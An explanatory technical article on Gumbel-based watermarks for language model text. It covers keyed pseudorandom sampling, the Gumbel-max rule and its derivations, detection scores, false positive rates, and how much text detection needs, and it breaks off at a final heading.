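# Gumbel-based watermarks and recoverable sampling randomness in language model text

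## Random word choice in language models and the idea of a keyed mark

A watermark in language model text is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. Readers do not notice it, and it adds no characters to the text, but anyone with a secret number called the key can test a passage and estimate how likely it is that a particular model produced it. The pattern is possible because language models choose their words partly at random. Gumbel-based watermarks, named after a probability distribution for the largest of many random quantities, use the key to generate that randomness. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson devised the first one at OpenAI in 2022, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude now use schemes derived from it.

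### How a model picks a word

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, punctuation marks and parts of words. OpenAI's models had about 100,000 possible tokens in late 2022, according to Aaronson's *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. The model uses the prompt and whatever it has already written to compute a next-token distribution, which gives every possible next token v a probability p_v. Separate software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. These steps repeat until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the text.

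*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) defines a language model as a deterministic algorithm, one that always gives the same distribution for the same input text. The only random step is drawing a word from that distribution, so a watermark can replace that step and leave the network unchanged. Aaronson describes his scheme as "a sort of wrapper" around the neural net.

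Wang's lecture slides in *Advances in Watermarking Large Language Models* give the example of someone in a bar who turns to a friend and says "Hold my". The next word is "beer" with probability 0.5, "gun" with 0.3, "hand" with 0.1 and "blood-pressure" with 0.001, and the rest of the vocabulary shares what remains. To draw a word, we can lay the words end to end on a line from 0 to 1, so that "beer" covers 0 to 0.5, "gun" covers 0.5 to 0.8 and "hand" covers 0.8 to 0.9. A random number of 0.62 lands on "gun", while 0.31 lands on "beer". One prompt can yield many different answers because the random number changes between runs.

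Users and providers can reshape the distribution before the draw, mainly through a setting called temperature. The network outputs a number u_v for each token v, and the software makes p_v proportional to e^(u_v/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 1 "beer" is five times as probable as "hand". At T = 0.5 the ratio is squared, to 25 to 1, and at T = 2 it falls to its square root, a little over 2 to 1. Lowering the temperature therefore concentrates probability on the most probable tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, which leaves no randomness. Many systems also discard the least probable tokens before drawing. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Google's SynthID-Text watermark, counts all such adjustments as part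 of the next-token distribution. This is sensible for watermarks because only the adjusted probabilities enter the draw.

The entropy of a draw measures how much chance it involves, based on how evenly the probability is spread over the candidates. It equals −Σ p_v log₂ p_v bits, where p_v is the probability of token v and the sum is over all tokens. Two equally probable candidates give one bit, four give two bits, and a single certain candidate gives zero. Christ and colleagues explain that, intuitively, −log₂ of an outcome's probability is the number of random bits it took to draw that outcome, so a token with probability 1/8 took three bits. Entropy is the average of this number over all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities.

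Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives two examples at opposite extremes of entropy. After "The weather today was cold and", the next word might well be "overcast" or "grey", and it hardly matters which, while "sugary" is very unlikely. After "2 + 2 =", the model puts nearly all the probability on "4". In a discussion of Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the answer would be "5" with similar certainty, because entropy depends on all the preceding text, not just the last few symbols. Other cases fall between these extremes. Aaronson said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that a GPT model gave "hill" a probability of more than 99 per cent after "The ball rolls down the". If the probability is exactly 99 per cent and there is only one other possible word, the entropy is 0.08 bits, so about a dozen such tokens have as much entropy as one even choice between "overcast" and "grey".

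Length alone does not make a text easy to watermark. In an example from Wang's slides, a model is asked to repeat "Goal!" 500 times like a football commentator, and the output clearly could not be watermarked easily. Anthropic expects computer code to carry less of a mark than other text, since much of it has to be exact. In *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, a 2026 blog post, Aaronson replied to a doubtful reader that most code should still have plenty of entropy, because programmers choose variable names and spacing, and can write c=a+b or c=b+a. Both can be right, since code may be more constrained than prose and still leave thousands of free choices in a long program. Entropy also depends on the model. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can lower entropy further.

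### Replacing chance with a key

In cryptography, a key is a long secret number. A pseudorandom function is a procedure, usually public, that computes a number from the key and some other input. The function is deterministic, so the same key and input always give the same number. But a small change in the input produces a number with no discernible relation to the first, and nobody can predict either number without the key.

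Cryptographers define "looks random" precisely with a game. A player is given a sealed box that returns a number for each input. The box contains either the function being tested, with a randomly chosen secret key, or a huge table of truly random numbers. The player may choose many inputs and study the outputs before guessing which one the box contains. The function counts as pseudorandom if no player with a feasible amount of computing time can do noticeably better than a coin toss. Trying every key is infeasible when the key has, say, 128 binary digits, since there are more than 10^38 possible keys. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but Christ and colleagues assume that they do, as is standard in cryptography.

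At each step, the watermarking software uses a pseudorandom function to compute a keyed number r_v between 0 and 1 for each candidate next token v. The function's inputs are the key, the last k tokens (k is the context length) and v. At the time of the AXRP interview, Aaronson was using runs of five tokens, which means four tokens of context and the candidate.

Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally probable and no other word is possible. The software picks whichever has the larger keyed number. To a reader without the key, the choice looks like a coin toss, and it may go the other way in the next sentence, where the preceding words are different. Someone with the key can recompute both numbers and find that the chosen word has the larger one. The larger of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, while the keyed number of a word chosen without the key averages 1/2. One word provides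 little evidence, but the excess adds up over many words, and in November 2022 Aaronson reported that a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal. When only one word is possible, its keyed number averages 1/2 with or without the watermark, so the token after "2 + 2 =" adds no evidence.

Candidate tokens are rarely equally probable, so the general case uses a formula, the Gumbel-max rule, which combines the keyed numbers with the probabilities so that each token v is still chosen with probability exactly p_v. The detector does not need those probabilities, because the keyed numbers depend only on the key and the tokens in the text. It could not reconstruct the probabilities without the prompt, which the person checking an essay seldom has. A reader of Aaronson's blog was confused about how detection could work without the probabilities, and Aaronson replied that this was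 in some sense the main technical problem his scheme had solved.

Anthropic uses a game of Monopoly to explain replacing random numbers with pseudorandom ones. Instead of rolling a die, the players read their moves from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen place such as the 1,012,845th digit after the decimal point, which is a 6. The game is no different for them, but someone who knows pi and later obtains the list of moves can work out that pi probably supplied them. The analogy illustrates well why the players lose nothing, but it illustrates secrecy rather poorly, because pi is public and a computer could quickly try the first few million starting places. A pseudorandom function with a long key makes such a search impractical.

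The Monopoly example doesn't show that keyed numbers can be distinguished from random ones when a context repeats. Suppose a model continues the same sentence about the weather a hundred times. With true randomness, "overcast" and "grey" each appear about fifty times. With a fixed key and the same preceding tokens, the keyed numbers are the same on every run, so the model always picks the same word. Christ and colleagues, who knew of Aaronson's project from his blog, understood it to guarantee that nobody without the key can tell marked from unmarked output, as long as they never see two texts that share a passage of a certain length. Their own construction doesn't need that condition and stays undetectable even to a user who repeatedly sends the model any prompts they like. For a single draw in a fresh context, though, the simple scheme is also undetectable to anyone who cannot break the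 pseudorandom function.

### Style classifiers and stored outputs

People can try to recognise machine text without any key. The most common tools are classifiers, programs trained on examples of human and machine writing to look for habits of style, such as AI models' frequent use of the word "quietly", which Anthropic mentions. Their great advantage is that they need no cooperation from the company that runs the model, whereas a watermark is present only if the provider added it. However, their errors are harder to control. Aaronson recalled on AXRP that early classifiers had attributed the Declaration of Independence and parts of the Bible to a machine, and Dathathri and colleagues point to higher false positive rates (the share of human texts that a detector wrongly reports) for some groups, such as non-native speakers.

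In 2023 Aaronson also expected classifiers to become less effective over time. He argued that a language model's whole purpose is to predict what a human would write, so better models should leave less for a classifier to find. By 2026, however, he was sending colleagues who suspected their students of cheating to Pangram, a leading commercial classifier, as a first line of defence. A passage that a reader quoted under the same blog post offers a possible explanation. It says that companies now train models to prefer some ways of writing over others, and Pangram detects those preferences. GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the hardest to catch because they only imitated the distribution of human writing. If so, the classifier depends on a by-product of training that may change with the next model, while the statistics of a keyed mark do not depend on whether the prose sounds human.

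A provider could also store everything its model writes and search the store for suspicious texts. Aaronson thinks companies should keep such logs for safety, and that police may need them to investigate crimes. Letting the public search them is harder. Websites can check a password without storing it by comparing scrambled versions, called hashes, but this finds only exact matches, and people copy one paragraph out of three and change a few words. Searching for shared snippets instead starts to reveal what other customers have asked for. A match can also be a coincidence, since a list of the first hundred prime numbers will be in the store even if a person typed the copy being checked.

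A keyed mark doesn't need the store, and checking for it requires neither the model nor the prompt. However, the check only tests whether a model using this key was involved in writing the text. A positive result means that one probably was. After a negative result, the text could still have come from a person, another company's model, or the same model if the passage was too short or too predictable to carry the mark.

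### Where the idea came from

Aaronson, a theorist of quantum computing at the University of Texas at Austin, began a year's leave at OpenAI in 2022, looking for a safety problem on which theoretical computer science could make headway. He told AXRP that he was partly inspired by trolls who were impersonating people on his blog, which language models would make much easier. He thought of marking text that summer, and in the autumn he realised that text could be marked without lowering its quality. By the time he described the project in his Austin lecture in November, the OpenAI engineer Hendrik Kirchner had built a working prototype. Aaronson did not follow this with a paper, but he gave many talks. One seems to have been a public lecture at Stanford in October 2023, announced in Stanford Mathematics Research Center's *Neurocryptography* (2023) as covering progress on making AI outputs detectable.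 He recalled in 2026 that by the time he sat down to write, the field had absorbed the scheme and moved on. As far as he knows, it was the first proposal for watermarking the output of large language models.

### The uses of recoverable randomness

A keyed draw is evidence of a text's origin because someone can reconstruct it afterwards, but this also makes abuse possible. If OpenAI published its key so that anybody could check a text, a competitor could build a chatbot that says horrible things in text carrying OpenAI's mark. Aaronson and his interviewer, Daniel Filan, recognized this risk in 2023. A provider that gave each customer a different key could use the mark to identify who had requested a text, although Anthropic states that its own mark carries no information about users. Unmarked text also carries some risk, because ordinary sampling software computes its "random" numbers from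 a single starting number, the seed. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) shows that an outsider can sometimes recover that seed from the text alone.

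## Choosing the next token with the Gumbel-max rule

When two tokens are equally probable, the software only has to compare their keyed numbers. Aaronson explained that case in his Austin lecture and called the general one "a little more technical". A token with probability 0.01 must be chosen one time in a hundred, even though its keyed number is spread evenly between 0 and 1, as every other token's is. The Gumbel-max rule therefore raises each token's keyed number r_v to the power 1/p_v, where p_v is the token's probability, and chooses the token with the largest result. Since r_v is less than 1, a large exponent shrinks it, so an improbable token needs a very high keyed number to be chosen.

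### The algorithm

The software writes each token in five steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and everything written so far, then apply the temperature and any cut-off for improbable tokens. This gives p_v for each candidate v.
2. Take the last k tokens of the text.
3. Feed them into the pseudorandom function with the key and each candidate v. This gives r_v.
4. Choose the candidate with the largest r_v^(1/p_v).
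5. Append it to the text and return to step 1, unless it is the token that marks the end.

The context length k is small; *Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* (Lattimore, 2026) gives k = 3 as an example. The model reads the whole text in step 1, but step 3 uses only the last k tokens. With k = 3, two passages that end in the same three tokens therefore have the same keyed numbers but usually different probabilities, so they can continue differently.

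The keyed numbers are derived from the preceding tokens because they have to change from step to step, and the detector has to work out which set belongs to which token. *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, 2023) discusses the alternatives. If k, the number of preceding tokens used, is 0, a single set of keyed numbers serves the whole text, which biases the writing towards the same tokens throughout and weakens security. Deriving a new set from each token's position avoids this, but if someone deletes a sentence, the detector matches every later token with the wrong numbers. If the numbers depend on the last k tokens instead, the detector matches them correctly again k tokens after an edit. A larger k gives more varied keyed numbers but makes the watermark easier to damage by editing.

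Implementations of the pseudorandom function differ. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a watermark from Meta, multiplies the key and the vocabulary IDs of the candidate and context tokens by different large primes, so that the order of the context tokens matters. It then adds the products, scrambles the bits and rescales the result to lie between 0 and 1. *CertMark* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026), a watermark that carries a message, mixes the context tokens one at a time into a 64-bit number. It keeps 53 bits of the output and places r_v at the midpoint of one of 2^53 equal intervals, so r_v is never exactly 0 or 1 and its logarithm stays finite. *CertMark* uses a fast, non-cryptographic function, and notes that a cryptographic one could replace it but would take more computation per token. A non-cryptographic function may not pass the sealed-box test, which matters for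 secrecy, but the Gumbel-max rule itself needs only keyed numbers that are evenly spread and independent of one another.

### A step with numbers

Suppose that after "The weather today was cold and" only three words can come next, each a single token: "grey" with probability 0.5, "overcast" with 0.3 and "damp" with 0.2. The key and the last k tokens determine their keyed numbers, which are 0.40, 0.85 and 0.30 respectively.

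| Candidate | p | r | r^(1/p) | −ln(r)/p | ln p − ln(−ln r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.83 | −0.61 |
| overcast | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| damp | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 6.02 | −1.80 |

The software writes "overcast", although "grey" was more probable. With the other keyed numbers unchanged, "grey" would have needed a keyed number above 0.76 to be chosen, and "damp" one above 0.90. The last two columns belong to other forms of the rule, explained below.

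With the key fixed, the software writes "overcast" here every time. Across all possible keys, the choices match the model's probabilities, with half of the keys leading to "grey", three in ten to "overcast" and two in ten to "damp". Fernandez and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that one set of keyed numbers may select an unlikely word, but the average over keys follows the model's distribution.

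### Why each token has the right probability

The Gumbel-max rule works like a raffle. Suppose there are ten tickets, five for "grey", three for "overcast" and two for "damp", each with a random number between 0 and 1 written on it. The ticket with the highest number wins. Each ticket has the same chance, so the three words win with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Only the best ticket for each word matters, and we can produce its number without drawing the others. The best of five tickets is below x with probability x^5. A single random number r raised to the power 1/5 has the same distribution, because r^(1/5) is below x exactly when r is below x^5. So r^(1/5) can replace the five tickets for "grey", and r^(1/3) and r^(1/2) can replace those for "overcast" and "damp", each with its own r. Raising all three results to the tenth power keeps their order and turns them into r^(1/0.5), r^(1/0.3)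 and r^(1/0.2), the quantities in the Gumbel-max rule.

Probabilities that are not neat fractions require a different argument, which Fernandez and colleagues set out formally. Let t_v = −ln(r_v)/p_v. Taking a logarithm preserves order and the minus sign reverses it, so the token with the largest r_v^(1/p_v) has the smallest t_v. For any s ≥ 0, t_v exceeds s exactly when r_v is less than e^(−p_v s). Because r_v is a random number between 0 and 1, this happens with probability e^(−p_v s), so t_v is an exponential random variable with rate p_v. Exponential random variables describe waiting times, such as the time until a radioactive atom decays, and a higher rate means a shorter average wait.

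The choice of a token is now a race in which the shortest time wins. For token v to win at time s, its own time must be s and all the others must be longer. Since the times are independent, we multiply the probability density of the first event by the probabilities of the rest:

p_v e^(−p_v s) × (the product of e^(−p_w s) over all other tokens w) = p_v e^(−s)

The exponents add up to −s because the probabilities add up to 1. Integrating p_v e^(−s) over s from 0 to infinity gives p_v, as required.

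Batorski and colleagues deal with the special cases. For a token with probability zero, 1/p_v is undefined, so the software leaves the token out of the race. Ties have probability zero because the times vary continuously. If only one token is possible, it wins with probability 1. The winning probability of exactly p_v assumes ideal random numbers, which software approximates with pseudorandom numbers of finite precision.

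The rule is distortion-free for one token, as *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses the term, meaning that it leaves that token's probabilities unchanged when averaged over random keys. It is distortion-free for a whole text only if every step also uses fresh keyed numbers, and a repeated context produces the same numbers again.

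Simpler formulas don't preserve the model's probabilities, even for one token. Suppose we chose the token with the largest p_v × r_v, and the two candidates had probabilities 0.75 and 0.25. The second would be chosen only when its keyed number was more than three times the first's, which happens one time in six instead of one in four.

*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2024) considers all rules that compute a value V(p_v, r_v) for each token and choose the token with the largest value. It adds the natural requirement that when two tokens are merged, the merged token's value is distributed like the larger of the two original values. For example, we could count "grey" and "overcast" as one token with probability 0.8. Let F_p(x) be the chance that a token of probability p has a value of at most x. The larger of two independent values is at most x only if both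 are, so F_(p+q)(x) = F_p(x) × F_q(x), which gives F_p(x) = F_1(x)^p. If V also increases with r, it must be an increasing function of r^(1/p), so every such rule chooses the same token as the Gumbel-max rule.

### Gumbel noise and exponential minimum sampling

The rule takes its name from a third way of writing it. The smallest t_v has the largest −ln t_v, and

−ln t_v = ln p_v − ln(−ln r_v).

The last term, −ln(−ln r_v), is at most z with probability exp(−e^(−z)), so it follows the standard Gumbel distribution. The software can therefore choose a token by adding independent Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each token's probability and taking the largest total. *MirrorMark* (2026) traces this general method of random sampling to a 1954 work by Gumbel. The watermark differs only in taking the noise from a key.

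This form also shows how temperature affects the choice. If u_v is the network's raw output for token v and T is the temperature, then ln p_v equals u_v/T minus a constant that is the same for every token. Dropping the constant and multiplying every total by T doesn't change which total is largest. The software therefore chooses the token with the largest u_v + T × (Gumbel noise), where the temperature sets the strength of the noise.

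Kuditipudi and colleagues call choosing the token with the smallest −ln(r_v)/p_v "exponential minimum sampling" and describe it as a close relative of the Gumbel trick. Given the same keyed numbers, all three forms give the same token, which is "overcast" in the table's example. *SimKey* (2025) describes the exponential form as numerically stable. This form avoids powers such as 0.5^2000, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to zero.

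Sander and colleagues list another method as equivalent, in which a single keyed number picks a point on the line of words from the bar example. This gives every token the same probability as the Gumbel-max rule does, but a given key will often lead to a different token. A detector could recompute the keyed number 0.62, but it would need the model's probabilities to determine that "gun" covered the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8.

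### Detection without the prompt or the model

With the Gumbel-max rule, the keyed numbers do not depend on the probabilities. To check a text, the detector splits it into tokens as the model does. For each token, the detector feeds the key, the previous k tokens and the token itself into the pseudorandom function, which returns the r_v that the software would have used for that token.

The detector also computes less than the generator, since it needs one keyed number per position rather than one for every candidate. The decoder of Batorski and colleagues skips the first k tokens of a passage, which lack a full context.

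Lecture notes from MIT (2026) accordingly define a detector that receives the key and the text but has no access to the prompt or the model. Once it has the keyed numbers, it scores each token and adds up the scores.

### The keyed number of the chosen token

The less probable a chosen token was, the higher its keyed number tends to be. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026) contains a short derivation. Suppose token v has the keyed number r. It beats another token w when r_w is at most r^(p_w/p_v), which happens with probability r^(p_w/p_v). The probabilities of all the other tokens add up to 1 − p_v, so multiplying over them shows that v wins with probability r^(1/p_v − 1). For "damp", with p = 0.2, this is r^4. A keyed number of 0.5 gives it a 6 per cent chance of being chosen, and 0.9 gives it 66 per cent.

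Dividing by the overall chance p_v gives the distribution of r when v wins. This is the Beta(1/p_v, 1) distribution, with density (1/p_v) r^(1/p_v − 1). The chance that r is at most x is x^(1/p_v), and the average of r is 1/(1 + p_v). That average is 0.67 for a chosen token with probability 0.5, 0.77 for probability 0.3, 0.83 for 0.2 and 0.99 for 0.01.

The race explains why, because the winning time follows an exponential distribution with rate 1 whichever token wins. Sander and colleagues state this independence explicitly, while Fernandez and colleagues had left it out of their proof. Since r_v = e^(−p_v t_v), a token with a small p_v can only have an ordinary winning time if its keyed number is very close to 1. The rule still chooses "damp" in two cases out of ten, so it does not favour improbable tokens, but those are mostly the cases in which the keyed number for "damp" is unusually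 high.

We find a whole step's contribution by averaging over the tokens that the software might choose. In the combined distribution, which Lattimore gives, the chance that the chosen token's r is at most x equals the sum of p_v x^(1/p_v) over all tokens. This sum is never more than x. In the weather example, r averages 0.73. After "The ball rolls down the", if "hill" has probability 0.99 and there is one other candidate, the average is only 0.507, barely above the 0.5 average for unmarked text.

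*Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* notes that the average r of the chosen token depends on how the other tokens divide the remaining probability, as well as on the leading token's probability. When the leading token has probability 0.5, the average is 0.67 if one other token has the rest and 0.83 if 500 tokens share it equally.

One token usually has much of the probability at each step. *HeavyWater and SimplexWater* (Tsur, Long and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama and Mistral models performed routine tasks, the most probable token had a probability of at least one half in over 90 per cent of steps. Most tokens in such text therefore carry a weak watermark signal.

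### Certain tokens and temperature zero

A token with probability 1 adds no evidence, because its Beta(1/p_v, 1) distribution becomes Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Kuditipudi and colleagues point out that no distortion-free watermark can have any power to detect text from a deterministic model. The marked and unmarked outputs would be identical, so no detector could distinguish them.

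At temperature zero, every step is like this, because the noise term T × (Gumbel noise) vanishes and the key has no influence on the text. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson therefore describes the scheme as one for models running at a nonzero temperature.

The signal weakens gradually as the temperature falls. If the weather probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at T = 1, the chosen token's keyed number averages 0.73. The average falls to 0.68 at T = 0.5 and 0.55 at T = 0.2. Fernandez and colleagues measured the effect on whole responses from the chatbot model Guanaco-7b, using a thousand prompts and a context of one token. With the detector set to a false positive rate of one in 100,000, they detected 35 per cent of the marked texts at a temperature of 0.8 and 77 per cent at 1.1. The higher temperature also lowered a measure of how close the marked responses were in meaning to unmarked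 ones, from 0.62 to 0.55.

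## Detecting the mark and how much text it takes

After recomputing the keyed numbers, a detector scores each token, adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold to decide whether the text is watermarked. Aaronson's score is −ln(1 − r), where r is the keyed number of the token that appears. The score is 0.69 when r is 0.5, 1.90 when r is 0.85 (as for "overcast" in the weather example) and 4.61 when r is 0.99. Numbers very close to 1 therefore count most, and they come mainly from improbable tokens.

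### Scores in unmarked text

If nobody used the key to write the text, r is evenly spread between 0 and 1. The score exceeds s exactly when r exceeds 1 − e^(−s), which happens with probability e^(−s), so the score follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The sum of n independent scores of this kind follows the Gamma(n, 1) distribution, with mean n and standard deviation √n. Fernandez and colleagues use this to calculate the p-value of a total s, which is the chance that an unmarked text of the same length would score at least as high:

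p-value = e^(−s) × (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(n−1)/(n−1)!)

The detector reports a mark when the p-value is below the chosen false positive rate. It needs no sample of human writing to set the threshold, and the formula is the same for a poem, a legal contract or the output of another company's model. *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* builds its theory on this property. It calls r a pivotal statistic, meaning its distribution in unmarked text does not depend on the next-token probabilities, which the detector cannot access.

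### Scores in marked text

When the Gumbel-max rule chooses a token of probability p, r follows the Beta(1/p, 1) distribution, and Fernandez and colleagues show that the mean score is then H(1/p), where H is the harmonic number. For a whole number m, H(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m. A chosen token with probability 0.5 therefore scores H(2) = 1.5 on average, and one with probability 0.2 scores H(5) = 2.28. An integral extends H to fractions:

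H(x) = ∫₀¹ (1 − t^x)/(1 − t) dt

This gives H(1/0.3) = 1.92. The mean score for a step is the sum of p_v H(1/p_v) over all candidates v. In the weather example, this is 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.92 + 0.2 × 2.28, or about 1.78. A token with probability 1 scores H(1) = 1 on average, the same as in unmarked text.

When x is large, H(x) is close to ln x + 0.577, where 0.577 is Euler's constant. A chosen token with probability 0.001 therefore scores about 6.91 + 0.58 = 7.49 on average. If every candidate were improbable, the mean score would be about 0.577 plus the entropy in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms (one bit is 0.69 nats). The approximation fails for confident predictions, since at zero entropy it gives 0.577 but the mean score is 1.

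In all cases, the mean score is at least 1 + 0.645 times the entropy in nats, or 1 + 0.447 times the entropy in bits. The constant 0.645 is π²/6 − 1 and comes from a proof by Fernandez and colleagues. Their formula sums −p ln p over only the tokens that appear, which gives less than the full entropy. The bound also holds for the full entropy because H(1/p) is at least 1 + 0.645 ln(1/p) for every p.

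### A text of 200 tokens

Suppose a detector scores 200 tokens. In unmarked text, the total score averages 200 with a standard deviation of 14.1. A threshold of 234 gives a false positive rate of about 1 per cent.

A university that checks 10,000 honest essays at that rate will wrongly report about 100, so it may prefer a rate of one in a million, which raises the threshold to about 275. A bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put the threshold at 267, but about eight unmarked texts in a million exceed 267 because the Gamma distribution has a longer upper tail. Fernandez and colleagues criticised earlier detectors for relying on the bell curve, whose errors are largest at the low false positive rates that matter most for accusations.

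The table compares three kinds of marked text. Within each kind, the next-token distribution is the same at every step. The first uses the probabilities from "The ball rolls down the hill", 0.99 for "hill" and 0.01 for a single alternative. The second has two candidates with probabilities 0.87 and 0.13, and the third has the three weather words. The detection figures are approximate.

| Probabilities at each step | Mean score | Average total for 200 tokens | Detected at a 1% false positive rate | Detected at one in a million | Tokens to detect 95% of texts at 1% | Tokens to detect 95% at one in a million |
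|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.05 | 210 | 6% | almost none | 7,300 | 19,000 |
| 0.87, 0.13 | 1.30 | 260 | 94% | 19% | 210 | 550 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 1.78 | 357 | almost all | almost all | 35 | 90 |

A total of 260 has a p-value of about one in 20,000. That would be strong evidence that one essay picked out in advance was watermarked, but among a million unmarked texts about 50 would score at least as high. For the most predictable text, 200 tokens are nearly useless at either threshold, because the average total is only 10 above that of unmarked text, which is less than the random variation between texts.

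### Why predictable text needs so much more

The excess over the unmarked average grows in proportion to the number of tokens n, while the random variation grows only as √n. The excess per token also shrinks roughly in line with the entropy. The mark therefore becomes visible when n × (average entropy) exceeds a multiple of √n, which means that n has to grow as one over the square of the entropy. Aaronson proved a bound of this form. As Lattimore states it, detection succeeds with high probability once n is of the order of

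log(1/δ) / (average entropy)²

where δ is the permitted error probability. Halving the entropy quadruples the text needed. A stricter error rate costs much less, since going from one in a hundred to one in a million only triples log(1/δ). The table roughly agrees with both predictions. The text with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 has about a seventh of the entropy of the text with 0.87 and 0.13, and needs 35 times as many tokens at the 1 per cent rate. Lowering the false positive rate to one in a million makes both texts about 2.6 times as long.

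Su, Wang and Zhao (2026), in *Online LLM watermark detection via e-processes*, prove that the information a marked token can provide, measured as the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio between marked and unmarked text, equals the entropy of the token's distribution. This holds for every scheme that keeps the model's probabilities for each single token. Lattimore derives the corresponding minimum length. To keep both the false positive rate and the rate of missed marks at or below δ, even a detector that knows the model needs at least ln(1/(4δ))/h tokens, where h is the average entropy per token in nats. With δ at 1 per cent, the minimum is 57 tokens for the text with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, whereas the sum of Aaronson's scores needs thousands.

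Part of this gap arises because the detector lacks the token probabilities. From r alone, it cannot determine whether a value of 0.6 belongs to a near-certain token, where it is uninformative, or to an improbable one, where it is evidence against a mark. In the weather example, the entropy is 1.03 nats, but r alone provides at most about 0.35. The rest comes from the choice of score, which Lattimore set out to improve.

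### Lattimore's power-law score

*Refined Detection for Gumbel Watermarking* leaves the generation of text unchanged and replaces only −ln(1 − r). The new score is

min(1/√ε, 1/√(1 − r)) − (2 − √ε), with ε = ln(1/δ)/n.

Subtracting 2 − √ε makes the average zero in unmarked text. As r approaches 1, 1/√(1 − r) grows much faster than the logarithm in Aaronson's score, so the cap of 1/√ε prevents a single token with a high r from deciding the result by chance. For a text of 10,000 tokens with δ at 1 per cent, the cap is 46.6. A keyed number of 0.9999 reaches it, while Aaronson's score for the same number is 9.2. The sum no longer follows a Gamma distribution, but anyone can find the threshold by simulation, because r is evenly distributed in unmarked text.

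The gain is largest when each step has one dominant token and a rare alternative of probability β. Whenever the rare token appears, its keyed number is extremely close to 1, and the power law gives those few tokens enough weight to stand out. Lattimore proves that the required text length then grows roughly as 1/β, apart from logarithmic factors. When β falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the new bound grows about tenfold, while Aaronson's grows fiftyfold. Lattimore also argues that no sum of scores with exponential or thinner tails can achieve this rate, which rules out Aaronson's score and the one that Dathathri and colleagues use for SynthID-Text.

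The improvement depends on how the entropy is spread. If most tokens in a text are certain and a fraction β are even choices between two words, the free choices give only moderately high keyed numbers, without the extreme values that the power law relies on. The required length grows as 1/β² with either score, and Lattimore's bound is slightly worse because of an extra logarithm. A rough model that indicates where the free choices are would help much more, since the detector could ignore the certain tokens and need a length of only about 1/β.

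Lattimore shows that the new detector is near-optimal, to within logarithmic factors, among all detectors that do not use the model. The proof assumes that the next-token distributions are drawn independently from one common distribution, and that swapping any two tokens would leave that common distribution unchanged. Real text violates both conditions, since earlier words in a sentence shape later ones and some words are far more common than others. In brief tests, the power-law score beat Aaronson's on artificial examples such as the one with a rare alternative, but did slightly worse on language data.

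### Choosing a score for the least favourable text

Lattimore looks for a score that adapts to any text, whereas *A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* assumes that the most probable token never has a probability above 1 − Δ, for some Δ that the user chooses. For a fixed false positive rate, the chance of missing a mark falls exponentially as the text gets longer. The framework measures how fast this chance falls for each score under the least favourable distribution the assumption allows, and looks for the score with the highest worst-case rate.

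For Δ up to one half, the least favourable distribution has just two candidates, with probabilities 1 − Δ and Δ. The best score is the logarithm of how much more often a given r occurs in text of that kind than in unmarked text:

ln( r^(Δ/(1−Δ)) + r^((1−Δ)/Δ) )

With Δ = 0.1, this is ln(r^(1/9) + r^9). It never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, because with two candidates a keyed number close to 1 is at most twice as frequent in marked text as in unmarked text. Aaronson's score has no upper limit, so it gives such numbers too much weight in this worst case. Aaronson's rule is therefore suboptimal under the framework, and the framework's own score performed better in numerical experiments.

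Lattimore's score gives extreme numbers more weight than Aaronson's does, while the framework's score gives them less. The two results are consistent, because the framework's score with Δ = 0.001 also works well if the user knows that the rare alternative has probability 0.001. Real text, however, mixes free choices with near-certain tokens, which break the framework's assumption for any useful value of Δ. Lattimore's score avoids guessing Δ but adds an extra logarithmic factor.

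A simpler alternative to Aaronson's score adds up ln r. In marked text, −ln r equals p_v times the winning time in the race between tokens. That time averages 1, so the mean of −ln r is the sum of p_v², compared with 1 in unmarked text. For the probabilities 0.99 and 0.01, the difference between marked and unmarked text is only 0.02, compared with 0.048 for Aaronson's score. The length of text needed is inversely proportional to the square of this difference, so the simpler score would need about six times as much text. Fernandez and colleagues found that it did not match Aaronson's.

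A provider that still has its model can also estimate the entropy at each position. Sander and colleagues multiply each score in TextSeal by a weight between 0.1 and 1 that rises with the estimated entropy, so near-certain tokens add less noise. They then fit a Gamma distribution with the mean and variance the weighted sum would have in unmarked text. Weighting with estimates from the full 27-billion-parameter model lowered the median p-value of marked texts from about 10^(−4.8) to 10^(−8.2). A compressed model of 0.8 billion parameters reached 10^(−6.2) and used 1.4 gigabytes of memory instead of 50. Fernandez and colleagues computed the ideal score from the exact probabilities. It gave extremely low p-values on untouched text, but any edit could raise them to the level of the ordinary test or higher, because a changed word alters the model's later probabilities.

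### Comparing whole distributions

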